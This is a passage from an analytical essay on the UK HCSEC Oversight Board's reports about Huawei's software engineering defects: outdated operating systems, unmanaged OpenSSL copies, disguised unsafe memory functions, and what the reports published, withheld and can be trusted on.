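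Huawei bought a special long-term support contract from the supplier. The contract helped with future repairs but did not change the operating system's design, which dated from a time when all programs on a machine shared one area of memory and had the same rights. The HCSEC Oversight Board explained that a single vulnerability in any program was enough to compromise everything running alongside it, whereas on a modern operating system an attacker who breaks into one program has to find another way into the rest. The design deserved the Board's attention because it made every other flaw on those boards more dangerous, though The Shape of Code could not see why the Board had mentioned the operating system and suspected a "techie gripe".

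Replacing the system was difficult. Huawei had its own Linux-based system, which kept programs properly separated, but the existing programs had not been written for it. Moving them risked introducing new faults, and some circuit boards lacked the memory or processing power to run Huawei's system. The NCSC also found Huawei's plans for maintaining that system unsustainable. Work to fix equipment in the network began 18 months after the NCSC's discovery. By then the United States had imposed, or was about to impose, trade sanctions on Huawei, and the HCSEC Oversight Board thought these had probably restricted the support that Huawei had paid for.

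Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the affected boards by December 2019. They dealt with another 35% in 2020, and a further 23% reached the end of their supported life that year, leaving 25%. The HCSEC Oversight Board called the progress "remarkable" for a pandemic year, since engineers often had to travel to the equipment. It said a national-scale risk remained but expected the work planned for 2021 to make it manageable.

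These figures are slightly less good than they look. Only 52% of the boards had been updated or replaced. Another 23% had passed out of support, and the Oversight Board did not say whether operators had unplugged them. Any still running were as vulnerable as before, and Huawei no longer had to fix them. The Oversight Board defined the remaining 25% as boards still in use and in support. It never gave the total number of boards, beyond calling it very large.

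### Uncontrolled third-party components

Besides the operating system, Huawei's products contained many other pieces of third-party software, including OpenSSL, a free library that programs use to encrypt their traffic. When OpenSSL's maintainers publish a version that repairs a flaw, attackers learn of the flaw at the same time as everyone else. Manufacturers then need to know where every copy is in their products so they can replace it before somebody uses the flaw against their customers.

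In a 2013 white paper, which the HCSEC Oversight Board later quoted alongside its own findings, Huawei claimed that a central repository let it manage third-party code throughout the code's life. In a spot check in Shanghai, the NCSC found that developers could use an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions, including some with known vulnerabilities and some that were no longer supported. The Board recorded the NCSC's conclusion that Huawei's basic process left its products "unsupportable in general".

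In 2019 Huawei removed some old and duplicate components, but HCSEC found that Huawei's developers often altered open-source code and kept poor records of the changes. A manufacturer that replaces an altered copy with the maintainers' repaired version loses its own changes. Huawei also bound some components together, such as an operating system and the application running on it, so nobody could patch one without the other. At the end of 2019 the NCSC still had "no confidence" that Huawei would maintain the components in its products.

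### Two versions of a 4G base station

The most detailed evidence comes from a comparison that the Board ordered in June 2018. HCSEC examined two major versions of the software for the LTE eNodeB, Huawei's 4G base station. Huawei had scheduled its engineering improvements to be largely in place by about the time it finished the later version. The NCSC hoped for broad and consistent progress but didn't expect perfection.

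HCSEC first counted how much of OpenSSL was in each version. The HCSEC Oversight Board published these results:

| OpenSSL code in the product | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 70, from 4 releases | 6, from 2 releases |
| Partial copies | 304, from 14 releases | 17, from 3 releases |
| Small fragments | From 10 releases | Still there |
| Files that Huawei had altered | A large number | Still there |

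The number of full and partial copies of OpenSSL fell from 374 to 23, but even one vulnerable copy can be enough for an attacker. The later version still appeared to contain code open to ten publicly known OpenSSL vulnerabilities, some dating from 2006, probably because some of the remaining fragments came from very old releases. An attacker would not have needed to discover these flaws, because descriptions had been public for up to twelve years. The Board did not say whether an attacker could reach the vulnerable code in a working base station, so some may not have been usable. The flaws still show that Huawei had lost track of what was in its product.

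HCSEC then looked at how the software handled memory. Programs often use a function called `memcpy`, which copies a given number of bytes from one place to another without checking that they fit. If the destination has room for 100 bytes and a message is 160 bytes long, `memcpy` writes all 160 and overwrites the next 60 bytes of memory. Safer versions of the function also take the size of the destination and do not copy more than it can hold. Huawei's own coding rules, which the company made mandatory in 2013, prohibited the unsafe functions.

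HCSEC counted both kinds of call in the binary for a circuit board that handles messages from outside the base station:

| Task | Calls to safe functions | Calls to unsafe functions | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying memory | Over 5,000 | Over 600 | About 11% |
| Copying text | Over 1,400 | Over 400 | About 22% |
| Formatting text | Over 2,000 | Almost 200 | About 9% |

An unsafe call is harmless if the program has already checked the length of the message, so not all of the roughly 1,200 unsafe calls are vulnerabilities. Huawei's developers also used the safe functions most of the time. But somebody has to check every unsafe call by hand, and one mistake may be enough to let an attacker in, particularly on a circuit board whose operating system does little to contain the damage. The table covers only one version of the software, and the Board didn't say which. It said separately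 that developers used fewer unsafe functions in the later version, but still too many.

Some of the "safe" functions turned out not to be safe. The C programming language lets a developer define one name as shorthand for something else, and the compiler makes the substitution before it does anything else. HCSEC found a definition of this form in Huawei's code:

`#define SAFE_LIBRARY_memcpy(dest, destMax, src, count) memcpy(dest, src, count)`

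Here `destMax` is the size of the destination and `count` is the number of bytes to copy. To copy the 160-byte message into the 100-byte space, a developer calls the safe function with 100 as `destMax`. The compiler replaces the call with plain `memcpy` and drops the 100, so the program copies all 160 bytes. A reviewer reading that line of code would see a safe function called with the right numbers.

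Another definition called the real safe function but passed it the length of the message instead of the destination's size. The function then checked whether 160 bytes would fit into 160 bytes, so the check always passed. HCSEC's count of calls in the binary probably recorded these as safe, so the true share of unsafe memory copying was probably above 11%. The count also left out indirect calls.

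The HCSEC Oversight Board wrote that developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it". A more charitable explanation is that Huawei had ordered developers to stop using certain functions, and redefining the names was the quickest way to comply without rewriting old code. In either case, searching the source code for the forbidden names would have falsely suggested progress. The published definition was one of the most useful details in the report, because it showed why the NCSC could not rely on Huawei's insistence that it had cleaned up its risky code. The Shape of Code, however, dismissed the definition as a bid for "hacker street-cred".

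The comparison also found that developers had switched off warnings from the tools that scan code for mistakes, and that they often mixed up number types when calculating sizes. For example, a program may check that a length is below 100 and accept −1, then pass it to a function that cannot represent negative numbers and reads it as about 4.3 billion.

HCSEC examined the base station again in 2019, along with another product, the MA5800. Huawei had corrected the specific faults from the earlier reports and improved on some measures, but HCSEC still found plenty of new evidence that developers were not following the company's coding rules.

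### The rejected plan and the $2 billion programme

By September 2018 the Board had spent a year asking Huawei for a credible plan to deal with the unsupportable software already in British networks. That month it narrowed the request to one product, the 4G base station, and set a deadline of 19 October, later extended by a week.

Most of the document Huawei delivered was a security analysis of what a base station does, drawn mainly from an American government guide to 4G security. It acknowledged HCSEC's findings but mostly described Huawei's existing processes and their intended results. Only a small part was a plan for change, and the NCSC and the operators rejected it. Huawei got another four weeks, then gave a presentation that, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board, showed no substantive progress. The NCSC wrote to the company on the Board's behalf that without a proper plan there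 could be no long-term confidence in Huawei's technology.

Huawei then accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years to transform its software engineering company-wide. The Board welcomed the money but called it "no more than a proposed initial budget for as yet unspecified activities". It pointed out that Huawei had made similarly strong commitments since 2012 with no discernible result. The Board therefore wanted to see improvement across several versions of several products, verified by HCSEC and the NCSC, rather than a single good build.

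A year later the HCSEC Oversight Board reported "no sign of genuine transformation". The NCSC had seen neither a credible plan nor a reasonable allocation of the $2 billion, and Huawei's 5G products were only slightly better than its 4G ones. The NCSC suspected that Huawei was fixing individual faults in products for Britain rather than changing how it worked everywhere.

Huawei's programme was only in its second year, and the NCSC's technical director had called five years roughly the best case, so the lack of better products by the end of 2019 is weak evidence that the programme was failing. The missing plan is stronger evidence, because a company can write a plan long before it has results. But the programme was formally outside the Board's remit, so Huawei may have had more detailed plans than it chose to show.

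### The fixed-access flaws of 2019

In 2019 HCSEC found critical vulnerabilities in Huawei's fixed-access products, the equipment that connects homes and offices to the network by wire or fibre. The flaws were in especially poor code that handles messages from users, and the equipment used the old operating system, which lacked modern defences. The HCSEC Oversight Board said that operators had to take "extraordinary action" to control the risk, but it did not say what the operators did.

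Huawei patched the flaws on time, but its patch added a command that switched off the product's extra layers of protection. The Board called this "a complete lack of security awareness". The Board mentioned serious vulnerabilities in a product that had already been through the $2 billion programme, and was apparently referring to this one.

The NCSC told Huawei to rewrite the message-handling code completely and redesign the product's security. Huawei updated a significant amount of the code but did not rewrite all of it. The Board was inconsistent about the deadline, writing in one passage that Huawei had committed to completing both tasks by June 2020 and in another that the parties had not agreed a date for the full rewrite. In 2021 the Board reported that Huawei had fixed all the vulnerabilities and rewritten "some of" the code, and that HCSEC had examined the code again. The Board did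 not mention the redesign.

### The record at the end of 2020

Huawei got better at fixing known problems in 2020. It fixed every vulnerability HCSEC reported that year, and work on the old operating system kept to the agreed schedule. But the HCSEC Oversight Board found "no overall improvement" in Huawei's engineering towards the quality the NCSC expected, although the board made some allowance for the pandemic.

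The Board gave very little evidence for that judgement. It listed configuration management, code quality, the control of components and the transformation programme as subjects it had discussed with Huawei in previous years, but gave no new findings on any of them. The detailed public record of these defects therefore ends in December 2019. Huawei's $2 billion programme was due to finish in 2023, but according to City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, the government had published no further report since 2021. The public has never seen the Board's assessment of the programme's results.

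### Carelessness or sabotage?

The NCSC said in both 2019 and 2020 that it did not believe the defects resulted from Chinese state interference. It attributed them to poor engineering and a lack of basic security habits. It published no separate evidence for this view, but the defects support it. Having 374 copies of OpenSSL would not help a spy gain secret access to British base stations, and disorder on that scale would make a planted flaw harder to rely on from one version to the next.

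The statement covers only the defects that HCSEC had found. HCSEC could not rule out malicious code in Huawei's products while it was unable to match most of the binaries in use to their source code. *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), by the law firm Skadden, called the 2019 report the most detailed public expression of concern about Huawei's security by any national government up to then, and said that it bolstered American officials' warnings. The report bolstered them only in part, because it supported the claim that the equipment was insecure but not the claim that Beijing had made it so.

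Even accidental flaws could be exploited by what the HCSEC Oversight Board called "a range of actors", which would include criminals and any state with a capable intelligence service. China was one of those states, and it had no need to plant a back door if it could find an overflow left by careless programming. Ordinary bugs are also useful to a spy because anyone who discovers one will see only bad programming. An attacker with the right knowledge and access might have been able to read users' traffic, change the settings of network equipment or stop part of the network from working.

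Most British operators had designed their networks so that outsiders could not easily communicate with equipment that did not face the public, which made access difficult for attackers. As far as the NCSC knew in 2020, nobody had exploited this set of vulnerabilities in Britain. The HCSEC Oversight Board also stressed that limited assurance did not mean the networks were more vulnerable than the year before, since operators who know about a flaw can work around it.

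This reasoning applied only to equipment that HCSEC had examined. The NCSC could give even limited assurance only because it understood the defects in that equipment fairly well, and as a last resort it could tell Huawei exactly what to repair, as it did once in 2019. Huawei's teams worked so differently that the NCSC could not assume that its knowledge of one product applied to another. It thought new problems were "highly likely" in products HCSEC had not yet examined.

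## What did the reports leave out, and who was told?

The Oversight Board never published a rule for what to leave out of its reports. Its terms of reference covered confidentiality and classification, but not whether a public report might help an attacker. The only way to infer where the Board drew the line between publishing and withholding is to compare what it published with what it must have known.

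The Board generally described the kinds of mistakes Huawei made and how common they were, but left out details that would have led a reader to a particular flaw in a particular machine.

| Subject | Published | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that HCSEC found | Types of flaw; "several hundred" in 2018 and significantly more in 2019 | Nearly all individual flaws, exact totals, numbers by severity |
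| Flaws needing intervention in live networks, 2015–16 | There were three | What they were and which operators had them |
| The old operating system | Its design weakness; the share of circuit boards dealt with each year | Its name, the products that used it, the total number of boards |
| The 4G base station | OpenSSL releases, counts of unsafe functions, the form of two definitions in the code | The base station's software version numbers, the location of the faulty code |
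| Fixed-access flaws, 2019 | Their cause and the mistake in Huawei's patch | Product names, what operators did to protect themselves |
| Ernst & Young's audits | Main findings and conclusions | The full audit reports |

The Board was a little more willing to name products when it discussed the general quality of their code. In 2020 it named the MA5800 as a product whose quality HCSEC had examined, but it did not name any of the fixed-access products with critical flaws.

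The HCSEC Oversight Board also became less guarded about the old operating system. In 2018 it wrote only of "security critical third party software", without revealing that the problem was an operating system. A year later it described the operating system as "well-known and widely used" and explained how the system handled memory. A specialist could probably have guessed the name from that, so withholding it can't have protected the networks much.

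Some other gaps are also hard to explain as protection against attackers. The HCSEC Oversight Board wrote in 2016 that the average number of issues per product had stayed roughly constant while the number of products assessed had risen by 27%, but it did not give the average or the total. For 2018 it gave a total of "several hundred", the most precise in its last four reports. For 2019 it reported a significant rise without a number, and for 2020 it gave neither a number nor a trend.

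The reports did not say how many flaws HCSEC had found, though the number would have been of almost no use to an attacker. They also left out the total number of circuit boards with the old operating system, although Huawei had given the Board data on how widely the problem affected British networks. That total seems similarly harmless, but perhaps it would have revealed too much about what operators had bought. The Board gave no reason for leaving out either figure, so readers could not tell whether an omission protected a network or a company's commercial interests.

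### The OpenSSL versions

The comparison of two versions of the 4G base station software is the hardest case to reconcile with this account of what the Board published and what it withheld. In 2019, the HCSEC Oversight Board published the release numbers of the OpenSSL copies in both versions, even though anyone can look up the known flaws in a given release. Full copies in the earlier software ranged from release 0.9.8 to 1.0.2k. In the later software, five of the six full copies were 1.0.2k, but there were partial copies from as far back as 0.9.7d and fragments from as far back as 0.9.6. The Board did not claim that Huawei had since repaired the ten publicly known vulnerabilities that the later software appeared to contain.

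An attacker could do more with this than with a phrase like "cryptographic weaknesses", which the Board used elsewhere. But the attacker would still have to work out which ten vulnerabilities HCSEC meant and which release of Huawei's software contained them, since the Board mentioned only an earlier and a later version. The attacker would then need to know whether the base station ever ran the faulty code, and how to reach it through the operator's defences.

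An attacker would need a copy of Huawei's software to answer most of these questions, and anyone who had a copy hardly needed the Board's help. OpenSSL, for example, normally stores its version number as readable text in the compiled program, where a simple search will find it. The reports therefore helped a capable attacker very little. They may have helped an amateur slightly more, by suggesting that Huawei's base stations were worth investigating.

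I think the Board was right to publish the numbers, because they made its conclusions much easier for readers to judge. Other engineers can assess the claim that one product contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, and Huawei could have publicly denied it, whereas "poor component management" is only an opinion.

In this case, the Board described a weakness before Huawei had fixed it. It was apparently willing to disclose weaknesses in current software as long as it did not show readers how to find and reach them.

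### Who learned the details

HCSEC sent the details of individual flaws to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. The HCSEC Oversight Board said this practice began in 2012.

Security researchers more often tell the manufacturer first and customers once a patch is ready. Under HCSEC's approach, more people knew about each unrepaired flaw, but operators could start protecting their networks without waiting for Huawei. HCSEC also built a system for tracking flaws, which Huawei's security incident team used as well.

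The three flaws of 2015–16 show how little of this reached the public. They required what the HCSEC Oversight Board called "specific intervention" in equipment that operators were already using. The government and the operators handled them through their standard processes, and the Board published only the number of flaws.

If a flaw was of national significance, HCSEC could delay giving Huawei the full details so that people in Britain had time to assess and reduce the danger. The HCSEC Oversight Board described such cases as rare but disclosed that one had occurred in 2019. It did not identify the flaw or say how long Huawei had to wait. The critical fixed-access flaws are an obvious candidate, because HCSEC found them that year and operators had to take extraordinary action, but the Board never linked them to the delay.

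For a while, people on Huawei's payroll in Banbury knew more about a flaw in a Huawei product than the company's headquarters did. Huawei's developers could not properly repair the flaw until they had the full details, so foreign operators with the same equipment would have stayed exposed for longer. Those operators were also not on HCSEC's list of recipients.

The only reason the Board gave for such delays was that Britain needed time to respond. The NCSC may also have worried that somebody at Huawei would pass the details to the Chinese state before British networks were safe. That would be natural given why HCSEC existed, but nothing in the Board's account confirms it.

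### No confidential annex

Despite all these omissions, the Board wrote in 2016 and in every report from 2018 to 2021 that it had agreed "there is no need for a confidential annex", and that the report therefore represented "the full analysis and assessment". It said the same of the first report in 2016 and of the third in 2018, so the statement covers all seven reports.

The lack of a secret annex most likely means that the Board had no further conclusions that it was saving for the National Security Adviser. Several hundred flaws were still withheld, but an annex would have been part of the Board's advice to the Adviser, who did not need hundreds of bug reports to learn how confident the Board was. It was useful for the public to know that there was no annex, because otherwise readers would have had to wonder whether the real verdict was in it.

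Still, "full" was an exaggeration. HCSEC studied the base station in what the HCSEC Oversight Board called an "extensive report", but the Board published only two detailed examples and a list of other defects from it. The Board's terms also made the management audit and the technical competence review confidential, so the public saw only summaries.

The Board also wrote to the Adviser privately. Its 2018 public report mentions correspondence about Huawei's unrepeatable builds and ageing components. The chairman had written about the builds in February, at least five months before the report came out. The Board did not publish these letters, though they may have contained nothing new.

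The Board's statement that there was no annex is good evidence that its own report had no secret part, but it shows little about what else the government knew. Huawei executives sat on the Board and agreed the text of its reports, so the NCSC could hardly have put information it was keeping from Huawei, such as the full details of the flaw it held back in 2019, into an annex they would read. If the government had a more secret assessment of Huawei, the Adviser would have received it some other way.

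### Reasons for publishing, and Huawei's objections

In 2018 the HCSEC Oversight Board wrote that it had "exceptionally" published technical detail in the previous two years, and that it intended to provide detailed assessments only periodically, when particular issues warranted them. It included detail again that year because Huawei's technical problems directly affected how much assurance the Board could give.

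The 2019 report was far more detailed. The HCSEC Oversight Board said it needed the detail to "explain and substantiate" its reduced level of assurance, and to help operators without a seat on the Board understand their risks. It gave essentially the same reasons in 2020.

The second reason is slightly puzzling, because operators without a seat already received regular updates from the Board's secretariat, and HCSEC told affected operators about flaws directly. Perhaps the Board was thinking of companies that used Huawei equipment but not HCSEC. The first reason is easier to accept, since Huawei's customers and the public had little other information with which to judge a serious criticism of the company.

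Individual members of the Board could not publish the evidence. The terms that the HCSEC Oversight Board reprinted in 2020 treated all information provided in connection with its work as confidential, and nobody could disclose it without its owner's written consent. The rule did not apply to information that was already public, or that the recipient already held or had obtained elsewhere without a duty of confidentiality. Members could also comply with court orders and other legal requirements, but there was no exception for a member who thought a report misled the public.

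The rule was based on who owned the information, regardless of whether disclosure would endanger a network. HCSEC was part of Huawei, and the terms did not specify who owned HCSEC's findings about Huawei's code.

Huawei probably could not have used the rule to keep defects in its products out of the annual report, because the rule applied "without prejudice" to the clause that required the report and let the Adviser decide its distribution. Without that exception, the rule might have let Huawei veto any publication of such defects.

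Huawei could still ask the Board to leave things out. In 2019 the HCSEC Oversight Board said it would "continue to take into account" Huawei's arguments that particular matters were commercially sensitive or unrelated to UK cyber security, as long as it could still properly report the risks. The Board made this commitment in a passage about Huawei's $2 billion transformation programme, most of which was outside the Board's remit, so Huawei may have mainly wanted to keep its internal plans private.

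The word "continue" implies that the Board was already considering such requests. The Board did not disclose what Huawei had asked for or whether it had removed anything as a result. The 2019 report contained damaging details about Huawei's code, so the Board evidently did not remove everything embarrassing, but readers cannot tell how much, if anything, it did remove.

The NCSC would probably have refused a request for the missing material. Every page of the reports from 2019 to 2021 carries a notice that the information is exempt under the Freedom of Information Act, even though anyone can download the reports.

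### The thinner report of 2021

The 2020 report included a section of technical evidence. Its main table listed nine problems and, for each, what the NCSC had expected, what HCSEC had found earlier and the status at the end of 2019. The Board dropped this section in 2021.

The HCSEC Oversight Board still reported on four of the nine problems: the old operating system, binary equivalence, the fixed-access flaws and the repair of vulnerabilities. It only listed the other five, including code quality and configuration management.

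The report read better for Huawei than its conclusion warranted, because Huawei had made progress on all four problems that the Board discussed in detail. The much more important finding of "no overall improvement" got far less space.

HCSEC had more evidence than its Oversight Board published. In 2020 it completed a software quality report, the kind of study that had produced some of the most damaging findings in earlier years. The Board counted this report among HCSEC's output but did not name the product or give the results. It added that HCSEC was still noting design and process problems similar to those in previous reports.

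The HCSEC Oversight Board also stopped stating a level of assurance anywhere in the report. The closest it came was a forecast that the NCSC would be able to provide "improved technical assurance" if the new telecoms security law worked as intended. Presumably this meant an improvement on the limited assurance of the previous three years. Readers had to infer that limited assurance probably still applied.

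The level of assurance had been the easiest part of the report for people without technical training to use, but they could also misuse it. Engadget's *UK report concludes Huawei's no threat to national security* (2015) turned the Board's finding that risks had been "sufficiently mitigated" into a claim that there was no threat. Readers could check that headline against the Board's own sentence, but in 2021 the Board offered no equivalent statement.

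The Board did not say in the report why it made the change. The pandemic had reduced HCSEC's testing, which might explain why there were fewer results, but not why the Board left out the results of a study that HCSEC had finished. The Board may also have been returning to its earlier plan of publishing technical detail only occasionally. The new law seems the best explanation, because the Board wrote that the law should allow the government to address Huawei's deeper problems "differently". If so, the Board may have seen less point in documenting those problems for another year.

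In 2019 and 2020 the Board argued that it needed to publish technical detail to justify its level of assurance. In 2021 it published very little detail and no level of assurance, yet it repeated that the report contained its full analysis and that no confidential annex was needed. The Board probably had more analysis and had copied that statement from earlier reports, because otherwise it would have judged Huawei's engineering with hardly any analysis.

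## Why believe the reports, and why doubt them?

People outside the arrangement could not read Huawei's code, visit HCSEC's offices or see the full audits, but they could look at who had signed each report and ask what the signatories would have preferred to announce. Nearly everyone on the Board stood to gain from announcing that the risks were under control, and hardly anyone from saying otherwise. On that basis, the critical reports of 2018 to 2020 deserve much more belief than the favourable ones of 2015 to 2017.

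### What readers could check for themselves

The HCSEC Oversight Board listed its members in its reports, so readers could see their interests. Huawei wanted to keep selling equipment, and BT and Vodafone had bought it. GCHQ had vouched for the testing scheme, and the government had let Huawei into the network. By the Board's count, 2018 was the fifteenth year in which the government had actively managed Huawei's presence in Britain, so it was awkward for officials to report "serious and systematic defects".

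The government also seemed to have few alternatives. In Commsrisk's *Watchdog Reports Huawei Security “Risks” to UK Telecoms*, the telecoms risk specialist Eric Priezkalns argued that Britain's position was weak because Huawei already supplied so much of its infrastructure. He found it hard to imagine officials forcing operators to switch, even if the need were urgent. The later decision on 5G showed that he had underestimated them, but if officials shared his view in 2018, they had a strong reason to play the defects down.

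A sceptic could answer that American officials were warning about Huawei by 2019, so a harsh report may have been less awkward than it looks. But the Board's text doesn't read like preparation for a ban. The NCSC told the Board that the existing strategy, including HCSEC, was still the best way to manage the risk, and said it did not blame the defects on the Chinese state. An agency building a case against Huawei would have had little reason to say either of these things.

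The embarrassment had limits, though. The Board wrote that the discovery of the defects was "an indication of the model working properly". If HCSEC had found nothing, the Board could have said that the risks were under control, so no finding about Huawei's products could have counted against the scheme. The Board's criticism of Huawei therefore deserves more weight than its praise for its own arrangements. Less weight is also due to the remark by Ciaran Martin, the Board's chair, that his regime was "arguably the toughest and most rigorous" that Huawei faced anywhere. Guo Ping, Huawei's rotating chairman, quoted that remark approvingly in a reply that Huawei (2019) published on 1 April.

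Readers could also look up Huawei's public reaction. In July 2018 the company said it was "grateful for this feedback" and committed to addressing the issues, as reported in ISPreview's *Gov Report Warns UK Telecoms May Face Security Risk from Huawei* (2018). A year later, the company said in its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) that it understood the concerns and took them "very seriously".

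In its two statements from 2019, Huawei did not dispute any of the figures in the Board's report, such as the 70 full copies of OpenSSL or the share of unsafe function calls. This is fairly strong evidence that the defects were real, because Huawei knew its own code, had a strong motive to deny the findings and had rejected similar ones in 2016. The figures were also specific enough for Huawei to refute if they had been wrong.

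But Huawei never admitted a particular defect in these replies, and it described the reports selectively. Its media statement said a "high-level plan" for the $2 billion programme existed, without mentioning that the NCSC was still waiting for a credible one. It also said, accurately, that the level of assurance was essentially the same as in 2018, but the HCSEC Oversight Board had left it unchanged because Huawei had made no material progress. In 2021, according to Total Telecom's *The good, the bad and the unclear*, Huawei picked out the phrases "sustained progress" and "remarkable" from a report that had found no overall improvement in its engineering.

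Readers could also compare reports from different years. In 2018 the Board forecast that every Huawei product in Britain would have repeatable builds by mid-2020. A year later it wrote that this was "currently impractical at any useful scale". The Board deserves credit for making a forecast that readers could easily check and then reporting that it had failed. It also wrote in 2019 that some serious vulnerabilities from earlier evaluations remained in newer versions of the products. HCSEC sent its findings to the affected operators, so several companies would have known if that was false.

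This consistency makes it less likely that the findings resulted from carelessness or a sudden political change. It does less to rule out a shared mistake, because HCSEC and the NCSC supplied the evidence every year.

In its 2019 report, the Board wrote that the number of vulnerabilities was broadly in line with previous years, given that HCSEC had completed 39 product evaluations, up from 27. It also recorded that Huawei rejected the 2016 findings and later accepted the criticism. The Shape of Code, the sceptical blog, was therefore wrong to object that the report had no comparison with earlier years and no mention of whether Huawei agreed there was a problem.

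The blog suggested one check that the Board should have adopted. Other researchers also find flaws in Huawei products and report them to public databases, so the Board could have published how many of those flaws HCSEC had found independently. If outsiders had found 20 flaws in products that HCSEC had already examined, and HCSEC had known about 15 of them, readers could have roughly estimated how much it missed. The blog asked about a flaw that Microsoft had recently disclosed. That flaw may have been in a product outside HCSEC's remit, but the method is sound and would have taken little effort.

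### What they had to take on trust

HCSEC's access to Huawei's source code was not seriously in doubt. Huawei's Guo Ping boasted that no other company in the industry would submit its code to such a review, and the HCSEC Oversight Board wrote in 2018 that Huawei had provided access and information when asked. Huawei and the board had opposed interests, so what they agreed on is probably true.

Readers could not tell whether HCSEC had adequate access to Huawei's code. For years Huawei's headquarters had sent HCSEC only part of it, and outsiders learned this because the Board chose to tell them. Huawei used the British government's access to its source code as decisive reassurance, but HCSEC could have been reading an incomplete copy of code that did not match the equipment in the network.

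The Board's technical competence also came mostly from one member organisation, the NCSC. In the 2019 report, the section on Huawei's engineering "comprises NCSC's report to the Oversight Board". Its conclusions were therefore one agency's opinion, endorsed by the Board's other members, who included officials, Huawei executives and operators. The NCSC was well qualified to give that opinion, but a Home Office official on the Board, much like the public, had to decide whether to believe it.

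The operators were in a better position to judge. Some of them went with the NCSC on technical visits to China, and they helped review Huawei's improvement plan for the 4G base station before rejecting it. They had paid for the equipment and were running it, so an acceptable plan would have made things easier for them. Their agreement with the NCSC is probably the best corroboration in the reports, though readers learn of it second-hand, from the Board.

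The NCSC's motives were harder to judge than its skills. It is part of GCHQ, which protects British networks but also spies on foreign ones, and could use flaws in equipment sold across the world. The Shape of Code asked whether HCSEC's real purpose was to find vulnerabilities for GCHQ to exploit, or to train staff who would later move there. Its only evidence was the high level of security clearance held by HCSEC's staff, which has a simpler explanation. HCSEC's normal practice of telling Huawei and the operators about flaws also counts against the theory, because a flaw then loses most of its value to a spy.

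There is some basis for the suspicion, however. HCSEC could delay giving Huawei the details of a flaw and did so at least once, and nobody outside could confirm that it eventually passed on everything it found. But if GCHQ had kept a few flaws back, the reports would have understated how insecure the equipment was, so the suspicion gives no reason to doubt their criticism.

### Huawei's money and Huawei's seats

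Commsrisk called HCSEC "supposedly independent" because Huawei paid for it, the same objection MPs and peers had raised in 2013. Other outlets made the arrangement sound more independent than it was. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* describes HCSEC's staff as experts independent of Huawei, although Huawei employed them. Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* repeats a government claim that the Board operated completely independently of Huawei, straight after mentioning that the Board's deputy chair was a Huawei representative.

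Huawei's funding did not stop HCSEC's analysts from telling the NCSC, the operators and eventually the public that their employer's software was badly made. Huawei doesn't appear to have punished them for it either. HCSEC's budget for 2018, the year of the damaging base station study, was 60% higher than its budget for 2017. Part of the increase covered an office move and other one-off costs, so the underlying rise was smaller, and the HCSEC Oversight Board did not publish the amounts. Still, Huawei would probably not have paid for new offices if it had wanted to weaken HCSEC.

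That reply works for the years when HCSEC's criticism became public. It can't show that the favourable reports of 2015 to 2017 were free from the same pressure, because outsiders can't tell whether a laboratory is satisfied or is withholding criticism. Money can also influence what analysts leave unstudied, and that influence doesn't appear in the findings or in an auditor's files.

The Shape of Code proposed that Huawei move its funding to an open centre outside government, whose staff would need no clearance and could speak publicly about their findings. Unlike HCSEC's staff, they could have contradicted an overoptimistic official summary. But Huawei would still have paid them, and nobody from government would have supervised the budget or hiring. They would also have had to keep quiet about unrepaired flaws to avoid endangering the networks, so they would have been less free to speak than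 the proposal suggests.

Huawei's seats on the Board are a separate problem. The Board responded in 2018, 2019 and 2021 that its members had agreed unanimously. In 2019, Huawei executives agreed to a text suggesting that some of their developers might be hiding bad code, and few executives would do that if they had good evidence against it.

The board's unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks because GCHQ had the final decision. If Huawei had refused to agree, the same findings would have been published anyway, and Huawei would have exposed a split and looked obstructive. So its agreement shows that it did not expect to win the argument, or did not think winning was worth the consequences.

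A board that wants everybody's agreement may also soften its wording to get it. Readers saw only the final text, so they could not tell whether this had happened. Because Huawei executives sat on the board, its harsh statements are more believable and its mild ones less so. When it wrote that there was no end-to-end integrity in Huawei's products, the position was probably at least that bad, but readers had more reason to wonder whether its statement that risks were "sufficiently mitigated" had been softened.

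### Was Huawei any worse than its rivals?

HCSEC tested only Huawei's products. Guo Ping pointed this out in 2019 and said he hoped other manufacturers' products would be tested too. Two years later Huawei still called itself "the only vendor to operate under a transparency centre". The complaint is fair, and the Board never answered it.

The more closely anyone examines a product, the more flaws they find, so a closely examined manufacturer like Huawei can look worse than one nobody has examined. Suppose two manufacturers each sell a router with 100 flaws. A skilled team spends a year examining one router in a laboratory and finds 60 of its flaws, while nobody examines the other. A careless reader of the public record will conclude that the second router is safer.

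The Board could fairly reply that it had never claimed to rank manufacturers. Limited assurance described whether HCSEC and the NCSC could manage the risk from Huawei equipment, and that would not change if a rival's equipment were just as bad. But the Board did make comparisons. In 2018 it wrote that Huawei's processes "continue to fall short of industry good practice", and a year later it described the ability to match source code to binaries as usual in a well-managed software process. It isn't obvious that most telecoms manufacturers met that standard at the time, and the Board offered no evidence that they did. "Good practice" may have meant what the best companies did, or only what textbooks recommended.

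Huawei offered its own comparative evidence. Guo Ping cited Cigital, an American company that assesses how mature a manufacturer's security practices are. Cigital had rated Huawei above the industry average in all twelve practices it assessed, and at the highest attainable level in nine. Guo also said that NCC Group, Synopsys and Nixu had evaluated Huawei's base stations and their source code on 14 indicators, and that Huawei had outperformed its competitors' communications products.

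The Cigital result is compatible with what HCSEC found. Huawei had many good written practices, including mandatory rules against unsafe functions and a central repository for third-party software, but the NCSC complained that developers didn't follow them. An assessor who scores a company's practices could therefore rate Huawei highly even though its products contained the flaws that HCSEC described.

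The evaluation of base stations could be a bigger problem for the Board because it covered source code and rival products. If it was sound, Huawei's software might have been better than average and still have deserved all of the Board's criticism, which would mean that poor software was alarmingly common in the industry. But Guo Ping did not name the rival products, list the 14 indicators or give the scores, so readers could not check Huawei's favourable summary. The Board had published much more detail to support its own findings that year.

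Guo Ping's other example was an accident in December 2018, when a fault in another manufacturer's equipment cut off data services for O2's customers in Britain for most of a day and took down SoftBank's network in Japan for about five hours. He said that the manufacturer had counted eleven affected countries. The accident shows that operators had reliability problems with other suppliers too, but it is weak evidence of which supplier's equipment is easiest to attack.

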